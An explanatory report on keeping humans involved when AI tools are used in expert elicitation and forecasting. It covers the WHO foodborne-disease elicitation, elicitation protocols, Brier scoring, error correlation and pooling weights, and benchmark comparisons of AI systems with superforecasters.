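# Keeping humans in the loop when AI tools are used in expert elicitation and forecasting

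## What is expert elicitation, and where can AI tools enter it?

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of experts' judgements about uncertain quantities or events, usually as probabilities or ranges. Agencies and researchers use it when a decision requires a number and there are too few data to estimate it. For example, a nuclear regulator may need the probability of an accident that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as slow and costly but invaluable where historical and experimental data are limited. It also warns that the more an analysis relies on elicitation, the more of its uncertainty rests on subjective judgement, so organisers should keep trying to improve the measurements too.

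Organisers can now hand parts of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models can draft questions, summarise evidence and comment on an expert's reasoning. They can also produce their own probabilities, which may match or beat human forecasts in some contexts. Following one elicitation from start to finish shows where these tools could enter.

### A real case: how much illness comes from food

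The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that unsafe food caused 866 million illnesses and 1.52 million deaths in 2021 (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026, *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*). The 42 hazards studied (germs, parasites and chemicals) caused 2.56 billion illnesses through food and all other routes combined, so the result depends heavily on the share of illnesses that analysts assign to food.

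That share is hard to observe because a person can catch *Campylobacter*, a common gut bacterium, from undercooked chicken, untreated water or a farm animal, and few countries have the surveillance to tell these routes apart. WHO therefore commissioned a team at Delft University of Technology to ask experts. *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways* (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026) reports that 146 experts supplied 1,463 assessments across 17 subregions of the world. For non-typhoidal *Salmonella*, the panels estimated that 59% to 74% arrives through food in nearly all subregions. Figures like these then went into the global estimate.

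### The stages of an elicitation

Most elicitations pass through nine stages: choosing the question, choosing the experts, preparing the evidence, private estimates, discussion, revision, aggregation, reporting and resolution.

An elicitation question must be precise enough that experts who agree about the world give the same answer. Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*, asked experts for the share of infections that arrive by each of six routes, and then for the share of foodborne infections due to each of 14 food groups. They counted food as the source only if it was already contaminated when it reached the kitchen, which excluded germs that spread from raw chicken to salad on a chopping board. Without that rule, experts could have appeared to disagree about biology when they only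 disagreed about the definition. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a handbook chapter on expert judgement in conservation, also advises asking experts for facts, never for what to do, and asking for numbers, since "very unlikely" may mean 0.1 to one person and 0.3 to another.

WHO put out a public call for experts in July 2023, and 850 people applied. Reviewers read their CVs and publication lists and judged 290 applicants eligible. The team found more candidates through recommendations and professional networks, and left out people who worked in industry. A good CV shows that someone knows the subject, but according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, studies have repeatedly found that credentials such as years of experience or peer recommendations typically do not correlate with accuracy under uncertainty.

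Next the organisers prepare the evidence, so that all the experts start with the same information. The WHO panel received a review of attribution studies from 2010 to 2023 and a summary of what people eat in each country. In training, the experts gave ranges for quantities with known answers and then saw how many of their ranges contained the true value. The team also showed them charts of WHO's 2015 estimates and asked what might have changed since. Seeing such figures can bias the experts' answers, because people tend to start from a number they have been shown and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

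Each expert then makes a private estimate. In the WHO study, experts gave a middle value for every share, plus a low and a high value that they thought had a 90% chance of enclosing the truth. People's 90% ranges typically contain the answer half the time or less, so some protocols ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, to stop people from drawing a narrow range around a number they have already settled on.

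Discussion lets the experts see one another's figures and rationales, the written reasons that accompany an estimate. It clears up misread questions and brings out evidence that only one member had. However, *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes a study of 211 teams in which discussion improved accuracy only in groups whose more accurate members were already more confident. The WHO study used a narrow form of challenge at this stage. Three task forces of specialists looked for results that made no biological sense, and the organisers asked experts with outlying answers to justify or revise them.

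Experts on a panel can change their minds without revising their recorded ratings. Baret, Révai and colleagues, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe a project in which computer scientists rated what AI could do, met online for three hours, and could then change their ratings. Many times during the meeting, the experts explained how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to do so. The recorded ratings therefore no longer matched the panel's views, and the project team had to supplement them with its own account of the meeting.

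Aggregation combines many estimates into one. It can be mathematical, such as a mean, a median or a weighted average, or behavioural, where the experts talk until they agree. Reporting follows, and it also leaves room for judgement. For each hazard, for example, the WHO task forces could keep the elicited estimate, merge food categories that the experts could not reliably separate, or replace the estimate with other data. WHO then gave final approval, and its member states reviewed the figures.

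Resolution means deciding, after the event, how a forecast question came out. If the question was whether a law would pass by December, someone checks in January. The WHO shares can never be resolved, because nobody can trace every infection to its source. Much of expert elicitation has the same problem, so the organisers need another way to find out whose estimates deserve trust.

### Four protocols

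A protocol is the fixed set of steps that an elicitation follows. In an open meeting, senior and confident people tend to speak first and the others adjust to them, although senior people are not generally more accurate. The protocols below differ mainly in how they prevent this adjustment.

In a Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet, and they answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator, who runs the protocol, sends back a summary of everyone's answers and comments, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The result is the mean or median of the last round. Anonymity protects junior panellists from pressure by senior ones, but whoever writes the summary has some influence over all the experts, since they all read it.

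IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts first estimate alone. They then see and discuss each other's anonymised estimates, and each makes a second private estimate. The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and does not push for agreement. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to concede in front of colleagues.

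SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgements, but it ends with the group agreeing on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks the experts what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion could reasonably believe, so they can agree on one without giving up their own opinions. SHELF depends on the facilitator more than the other protocols do. Baret and colleagues write that the facilitator has to involve every expert fairly, keep personal views out and avoid closing a discussion too soon.

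In Cooke's classical model, which WHO used, experts usually give their estimates without discussing them as a group first. They answer the real questions along with calibration questions, whose answers only the analysts know. Nane and colleagues wrote 41 calibration questions on topics such as food supply and sanitation, and used 13 for each combination of hazard and subregion. Analysts score each expert on calibration, which is how closely the expert's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated expert gives 13 ranges at 90% confidence, about 12 should contain the true value. Analysts also score how narrow the ranges are, because a range from 0% to 100% is useless even though it always contains the true value. Experts who do well on both scores receive more weight in the final average.

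The evidence for performance weighting is decent. A review of 73 studies that used Cooke's model found that performance weights beat equal weights in 74% of them. But equal weights have also proved robust, and good calibration questions are hard to write. The evidence that some structure is better than none is firmer. In an experiment with 227 people, Delphi groups gave more accurate estimates than groups that simply met and talked. The experiment did not include SHELF, IDEA or Cooke's model, so its results can't be used to rank them.

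### Scoring a forecast

When a question does resolve, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version.

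Squaring the error gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, but 0.20 if they report 100%. A scoring rule needs this property to avoid distorting the forecasts it measures.

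### Why independence matters

Averaging several experts' estimates works because their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

Suppose each of n experts has errors of the same size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts correlate at r. The error of the panel's average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

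m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of 12 experts with no correlation between them is equivalent to 12 independent experts. At r = 0.2 it is equivalent to 3.75, and at r = 0.6 to only about 1.6. Recruiting more people barely helps, because a panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent experts. At r = 0.6 that limit is about 1.7, so an organiser with 12 such experts would gain almost nothing from adding another hundred like them, and much more from finding people who know different things.

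The evidence on panel size is consistent with this. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* recommends 5 to 12 people, and describes a test in which pooling all 58 participants into one large group did no better than the average small group. The formula treats errors as scatter around the truth, so it leaves out errors that experts share. If all of them err in the same direction because they read the same mistaken source, averaging keeps that error whatever the size of the panel.

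An AI tool can make every expert on a panel more accurate and still make the panel's average less accurate. If all 12 experts read the same AI-written summary before they make their private estimates, the summary may make each of them better informed, but it may also make their errors more alike. If, for illustration, the correlation between their errors (r) rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the summary would have to cut the variance of each expert's errors by about 58% to keep the panel's average as accurate as before.

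### The roles an AI tool can take

"Using AI" in an elicitation can mean at least six different things.

| Role | What the tool does | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Drafts questions, finds and condenses evidence | Through what the experts read and what they never see |
| Adviser to an expert | Gives an expert an estimate or a critique | Through any expert who moves towards it |
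| Extra panellist | Submits an estimate beside those of the experts | Through its weight in the aggregate |
| Facilitator | Summarises answers and rationales between rounds | Through the feedback that prompts revision |
| Aggregator | Combines the estimates into one | Through the weights it assigns |
| Whole panel | Several runs of a model replace the experts | Directly, with no expert estimate to compare |

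The research assistant is often the most harmless of these roles, but its work can still influence what experts are asked to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how far AI systems could help people carry out attacks. For that study, a language model ranked test tasks by difficulty in three ways: by scoring each task separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. The researchers merged the three rankings, and human experts who ranked the tasks by hand largely agreed with the result. The researchers then used the merged ranking to choose which tasks to ask their panel about.

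An AI model's estimate can affect the result differently depending on whether the model is used as an extra panellist or as an adviser. If 12 experts finish their estimates before seeing the model's, and the model is then counted as a thirteenth panellist in a plain average, it has one thirteenth of the weight, and the organisers can report the result with and without it. If the model is used as an adviser and each expert sees its estimate first, nobody can subtract its influence later unless someone recorded what the experts thought beforehand.

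In some systems, the expert advises the software, which makes the estimates. AutoElicit, which Jackson and colleagues discuss, has a language model write the starting probability distributions for a statistical model. An expert can then add knowledge in ordinary sentences, which the language model incorporates into the distributions.

Facilitation attracts developers because it is laborious. Some Delphi studies have had more than 100 participants, and someone has to read and condense their comments between rounds. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) gives AI a supporting part in that synthesis and leaves the interpretation to a small panel of senior experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models with different assigned personas as the panellists and another model as the mediator, so people only specify the problem. Being able to run a simulated panel does not show that its answers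 can stand in for those of real experts. At the workshop of 22 specialists on which Jackson and colleagues drew, some participants worried that the approach had been validated so little, but there was also strong interest in testing it, mainly because suitable human experts are scarce.

### In, on or out of the loop

People who build or regulate such systems often promise to keep "a human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of that loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that decision-making systems have no such return path, and that the phrase mostly makes them sound safer than anyone has shown them to be.

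Papers use "human in the loop" to mean different things, so a buyer who asks for one could receive any of several arrangements. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, the human influences every decision the system makes. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the phrase for an expert who does a task in place of the AI, and describes an expert who reviews the AI's output as *on* the loop. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses it for an AI that works alone and hands a human only the cases it cannot handle with confidence.

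A more useful set of definitions is based on when a result takes effect. A person is in the loop if no result takes effect until a person has made or approved it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. A person is out of the loop if nobody can step in. One project can include all three. The user of *Scalable Delphi* is in the loop while choosing the question and out of it while the models estimate, discuss and revise. If an agency then required an official to approve the final figure, a person would be back in the loop, but that person might have seen none of the reasoning.

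That official could truthfully claim to have approved the forecast, and so could a panellist who had made an independent estimate, read the model's rationale and been free to reject it. The definitions alone do not distinguish the two. Wilson and colleagues would ask who is involved, at what point in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. For an elicitation, this means naming the stage, the person's role in it and their power to change the result.

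The WHO study passes that test better than most. Its review came after a first round of aggregation, and the reviewers were specialists in the hazards concerned. They could question outlying experts, merge categories or substitute other data. WHO decided whether to exclude an expert's answers for lack of relevant knowledge. These powers are substantial, and a reviewer could use them to remove a correct answer that looks strange as well as a mistake.

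## How accurate are AI forecasters, and does adding human judgement still help?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. An AI forecasting system is one or more language models with search, prompts and code around them, built to output forecasts. Professional forecasters still clearly beat these systems in the second quarter of 2025, so much of the writing on the subject from before 2026 is out of date.

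A human forecaster who is no more accurate than an AI, or even somewhat less accurate, can still improve the final estimate by making different mistakes, so equal accuracy is not enough reason to remove people from the process.

### ForecastBench

The longest-running argument about parity between AI and human forecasters concerns ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about future events so models can't have learned the answers in training. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events.

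In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems as accurate as superforecasters, people with a top record in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent evidence and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

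The institute (FRI) tested each leading system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but these results don't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss real differences.

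The human forecasts in the comparison are old. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024 and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI entries have since answered different questions, up to 3,076 of them, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. This adjustment stops forecasters from gaining by answering easy questions, but it assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as it is in 2026.

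Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a frozen human score. The ForecastBench superforecasters also worked largely alone. Good Judgment says that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and that teams consistently beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment.

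The objection about the frozen score is correct, and FRI had already conceded it in its caveats. FRI wrote that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be out yet. New forecasts would replace the outdated baseline, but they would address the point about teamwork only if FRI lets the superforecasters talk to one another and update their forecasts.

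The human score is a median of many people's forecasts, so it already has the benefit of averaging, which weakens the teamwork objection. One reader of an earlier FRI post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. That complaint is also weaker now, because leading entries such as Cassi's pool several models.

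Some superforecasters doubted the benchmark before the July results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on a survey that FRI published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Several thought such a win would mean little, because access to data helps on many questions and because, with enough entries, one will eventually get lucky. Luck could explain a single system at the top, but it is a poor explanation for the 17 submissions that ranked above superforecasters on dataset questions in July. However, quick access to data helps most on those questions.

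### Are the systems forecasting, or copying the market?

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and FRI had reported earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The source of a forecast matters a great deal in expert elicitation, because organisers usually turn to experts when no market exists, though it may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate number.

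Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts. On ForecastBench's index for market questions, where higher is better, a forecaster who only repeated the market price given in the prompt would score 70.93. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries score no better. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to have added something to the price. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

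A stricter test in the same analysis, corrected for the number of tests run, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably beat it. This test puts the entrants at a slight disadvantage because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price they saw. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market if each is tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus defends omitting the correction for these two because other people had named them beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which FRI named because it was already at the top of the table.

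FRI also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. They score 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, while answering 50% to every question would score 50. A model given the price can therefore look competent on market questions even if it has almost no ability to forecast them without it. FRI's basic models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so this result does not show how well Cassi could do without a market price.

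Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its written reasons for one meeting, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and one correct forecast is not enough to tell whether the extra confidence reflected skill or boldness.

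### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a comparison called FutureEval that avoids the frozen baseline. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares that team with the Pros on another set, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

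| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer figure comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The score uses logarithms, so on yes-or-no questions a 20-point lead means the Pros gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means about 1.003 times as much.

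The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros over the first four seasons, but then almost closed the gap. The difference was not significant in either 2026 season, though the interval for spring still included a Pro lead of almost five points. Good Judgment's statement in July that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin" is no longer true.

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots gain more from pooling. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots made the score worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer, because most are much weaker than the top ten. Many of the weaker bots probably also make similar mistakes, since more than a third of the bots in spring were Metaculus's own, running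 different models on the same prompt.

AI systems have also started to win open competitions. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest that anyone can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 edition and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. In the summer edition, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

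The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. The humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a season has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the placings. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. The Cup also shows how much AI systems differ. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot Metaculus entered in spring, a Claude model with a news search, came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, so an organisation that connects an ordinary chatbot to a search engine should not expect the winner's accuracy.

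### What short, resolvable questions leave untested

Tournament questions resolve within months because the tournament has to end. FutureEval's spring questions opened in January and resolved by May, and the Cup covers about four months. Human forecasts become less accurate the further ahead the event is. The *Hindustan Times* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems over several years, because good ones have not existed long enough.

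There is some evidence on how well people forecast over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts from a 169-person tournament held in 2022 on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so a record of forecasting skill was no more useful than subject knowledge over roughly three years.

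Policy questions are often conditional, such as how a risk will change if a government passes a particular law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with FRI staff, says that FRI had tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. A party may tend to win elections when the economy is already weak, so a weak economy after its victory is little evidence of what its policies did. FRI is studying causal questions in the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

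According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year. Forecasters with a good record on elections and oil prices may therefore be less accurate on a panel about AI risk. But some of these misses may come from the same mistake, since the capabilities of AI systems rise together.

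Scoring is of little use for comparing forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a plant a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and another gives it 0.1%. The chance of fifty years without an accident is about 61% if the first is right and 95% if the second is right. Such a record would therefore hardly distinguish the two forecasts, although one is ten times the other.

When the true value will never be known, as with the WHO panels' food shares, an organiser can only check the forecaster on other questions and assume that the skill transfers. That assumption is reasonable for a model asked about next month's inflation after hundreds of scored economic questions, but much less safe for one asked what share of *Campylobacter* infections comes from chicken in a region with no surveillance.

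### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

Suppose an organiser has two estimates of the same quantity, one from a person and one from an AI system. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. The person's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of h, the AI's have a typical size of a, and the two sets of errors correlate at r. If the person gets weight w and the AI gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is:

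w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

To find the weight that makes this smallest, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero. The result is:

w = (a² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

The denominator is positive unless the two forecasters make identical errors, so the sign of the person's weight depends on the numerator. The person's forecast should get a positive weight only if r is below a/h. If the person's typical error is 25% larger than the AI's (a = 1, h = 1.25), r must be below 0.8.

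| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the person | Squared error with that weight, compared with AI alone | Squared error of a plain average, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 39% lower | 36% lower |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 11% lower | 5% lower |
| 0.8 | 0 | no change | 14% higher |
| 0.9 | 0 | no change | 20% higher |

At r = 0.9 the formula gives the person's forecast a weight of −0.4, which would move the final estimate away from it. Few organisers could know the correlation well enough to risk that, so in practice the person's forecast should get zero weight.

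The last column gives the person and the AI equal weight, as organisers are most likely to do. With these error sizes, a plain average is more accurate than the AI alone only if the correlation is below about 0.58. Above that, averaging in the person's forecast makes the estimate worse.

Adding a person's forecast helps more when the person is as accurate as the AI. If their errors are the same size (h = a), the best weight is one half whatever the correlation r, and the squared error falls by (1 − r)/2, which is 25% at r = 0.5 and 5% at r = 0.9. The FutureEval results therefore describe the situation in which pooling the two groups is hardest to get wrong, although many people would take them as a sign that human forecasters are becoming redundant. If the AI systems keep improving while the people do not, a/h falls, and the person's errors must be less and less correlated with the AI's for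 their forecast to deserve any weight.

A small gain in accuracy from adding human judgement may not be worth the extra time and money. The *Hindustan Times* reports that a forecast from human superforecasters takes a week and costs more than $10,000, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A 5% cut in squared error could justify the difference for a decision about a vaccine stockpile, but it would not for most of the hundreds of smaller questions an agency might ask.

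### How correlated are human and AI errors?

The tournament reports rank people against bots but do not give the correlation between their errors. The spring FutureEval results hint that the Pros and the bots made different mistakes. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the overall scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams had made almost the same mistakes, neither would have won many questions by much. The bots were also ahead by 3.47 points on the 21 numerical questions and behind by 5.02 points on the 9 multiple-choice questions, although these are small samples.

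Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench questions and 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and models had predicted the size of the effects.

Their theory covers a person who does not know how good the AI is and wants a guarantee that listening to it will help. If human and AI errors are negatively correlated and the AI is at least somewhat informative, there is a cautious rule that always improves on the person alone. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation. On ForecastBench, the squared error was 0.154 with or without the AI under the cautious rule. On the survey experiments, the rule reduced the squared error from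 0.00524 to 0.00510, or about 3%.

The researchers also tried to make the model more useful by changing its prompt. Telling it to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. With this prompt, the squared error on the experiments fell to 0.00490, about 6% below that of the person alone. No other prompt made the correlation negative on either set of questions.

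There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 0.963, which appears to rule out any benefit from pooling. First, the raw human forecasts in that dataset are too inaccurate to be a good basis for measuring how human and AI errors relate. Their squared error is 0.514, about twice what a person would get by answering 50% to everything, although statistical recalibration reduces it to 0.154. Second, the raw forecasts' scores do not resemble those of superforecasters on the same benchmark.

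The other reason applies to any yes-or-no question. A forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin has made no mistake, but still has a measured error of 0.5, as does everyone else who said 50%. Suppose two forecasters of such events miss the true probability by 0.10 and 0.125, and their misses are unrelated. Their measured errors will correlate at about 0.95, because both include the same unpredictable part of the outcome. The limit a/h also rises, to 0.99, and the best weight on the less accurate forecaster is still 0.39. An organiser should therefore compare r with a/h, computed from the same questions, rather than judge r alone.

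Byun and Wilder's rule is also cautious by design, because it assumes that nobody has scored the AI. They prove that if the joint record of the person, the AI and the truth is known, any information the AI adds can reduce the error. By the same logic, information the person adds can improve on the AI's forecast. An agency with a few hundred resolved forecasts from both is much closer to having that record than a scientist using a new model for the first time.

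### Experiments that pooled people and machines

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, put people and software agents into the same prediction market to estimate whether a published finding would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The agents were trading programs trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. In April 2023, researchers from six fields traded alongside them for 12 hours on five claims per field. For three of the fields, the team also ran markets with people alone.

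| Field | People alone | People and agents | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

The figures are average absolute errors, so lower is better. The mixed markets had the lowest error in three of the six fields, and the paper presents this as support for combining people and AI. The individual prices support a much weaker conclusion. The agents gave every one of the 30 claims a 61% to 76% chance of replicating, so they barely distinguished good findings from bad ones. In sociology, the mixed market's advantage over people alone comes almost entirely from one claim, which it priced at 0.77 and the people priced at 0.23.

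Unlike the Brier score, average absolute error also does not reward honest probabilities. When the published prices are scored by Brier instead, people alone do better than the mixed market in economics, at 0.176 against 0.203. Across all 30 claims, the mixed markets score 0.246 and the agents 0.249, while assigning 50% to every claim would score 0.25. With so few claims and such weak agents, the experiment cannot show whether people add anything to a good AI forecaster.

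The AIA Forecaster, a language-model system that the investment firm Bridgewater Associates described in 2025, provides stronger evidence that a less accurate source can help. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, which here stands in for the judgement of many traders. Combining the two was still more accurate than using the price alone, because the correlation between their errors was below the formula's limit. By the same arithmetic, a person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecast if they have information the AI lacks.

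An older programme produced similar evidence. In the late 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on world events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of its systems, SAGE, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. SAGE combined their forecasts with those of statistical models and was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Some of that gain came from people seeing the machine's forecast before making their own, rather than from pooling the forecasts. The study also measured what machines added to people, and its machines were much weaker than today's.

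An organiser can't simply copy a weight from these experiments, because the right one depends on the people, the AI system and the subject. The organiser can estimate it from resolved questions if the people and the AI forecast separately and both sets of forecasts are kept. A reliable estimate needs many questions. With 30 questions and a measured correlation of 0.5 between the person's errors and the AI's, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. If the person's typical error is 25% larger than the AI's, the best weight on the person's forecast is 0.37 at the low end of that range and 0.12 at the high end.

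The result is not very sensitive to the exact weight. In that example, giving the person a fixed quarter of the weight would cut the AI's squared error by 26% at the low end of the range and by 11% in the middle, and leave it about the same at the high end. If the correlation were 0.9, the same weight would raise the squared error by about 8%. The correlation could easily be that high if the person had read the AI's forecast first.

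## Can language models stand in for a panel of experts?

The best simulated panels, in which language models take the experts' place, give central estimates close to the truth on questions whose answers researchers can check. But their stated ranges are usually too narrow, and the panellists tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of five provides much less information than five independent panellists would.

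The main attraction of using language models is that they save time and money. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz reproduced one cybersecurity panel with GPT-5.1 in five minutes for $1.69.

### How a simulated panel works

In *Scalable Delphi*, the user writes down the quantity to estimate, the evidence and the assumptions. The program then creates five panellists by giving one model five personas. For cybersecurity, these include a defender with ten years' experience of detecting attacks, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each panellist reads the same evidence and, without seeing the others' answers, returns a best estimate, a plausible range and a rationale.

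Another run of the model, acting as mediator, summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming who made them or recommending a number. Each panellist then confirms or revises its estimate. Finally, the program takes the mean of the resulting estimates, or the median if a few very high values would distort the mean.

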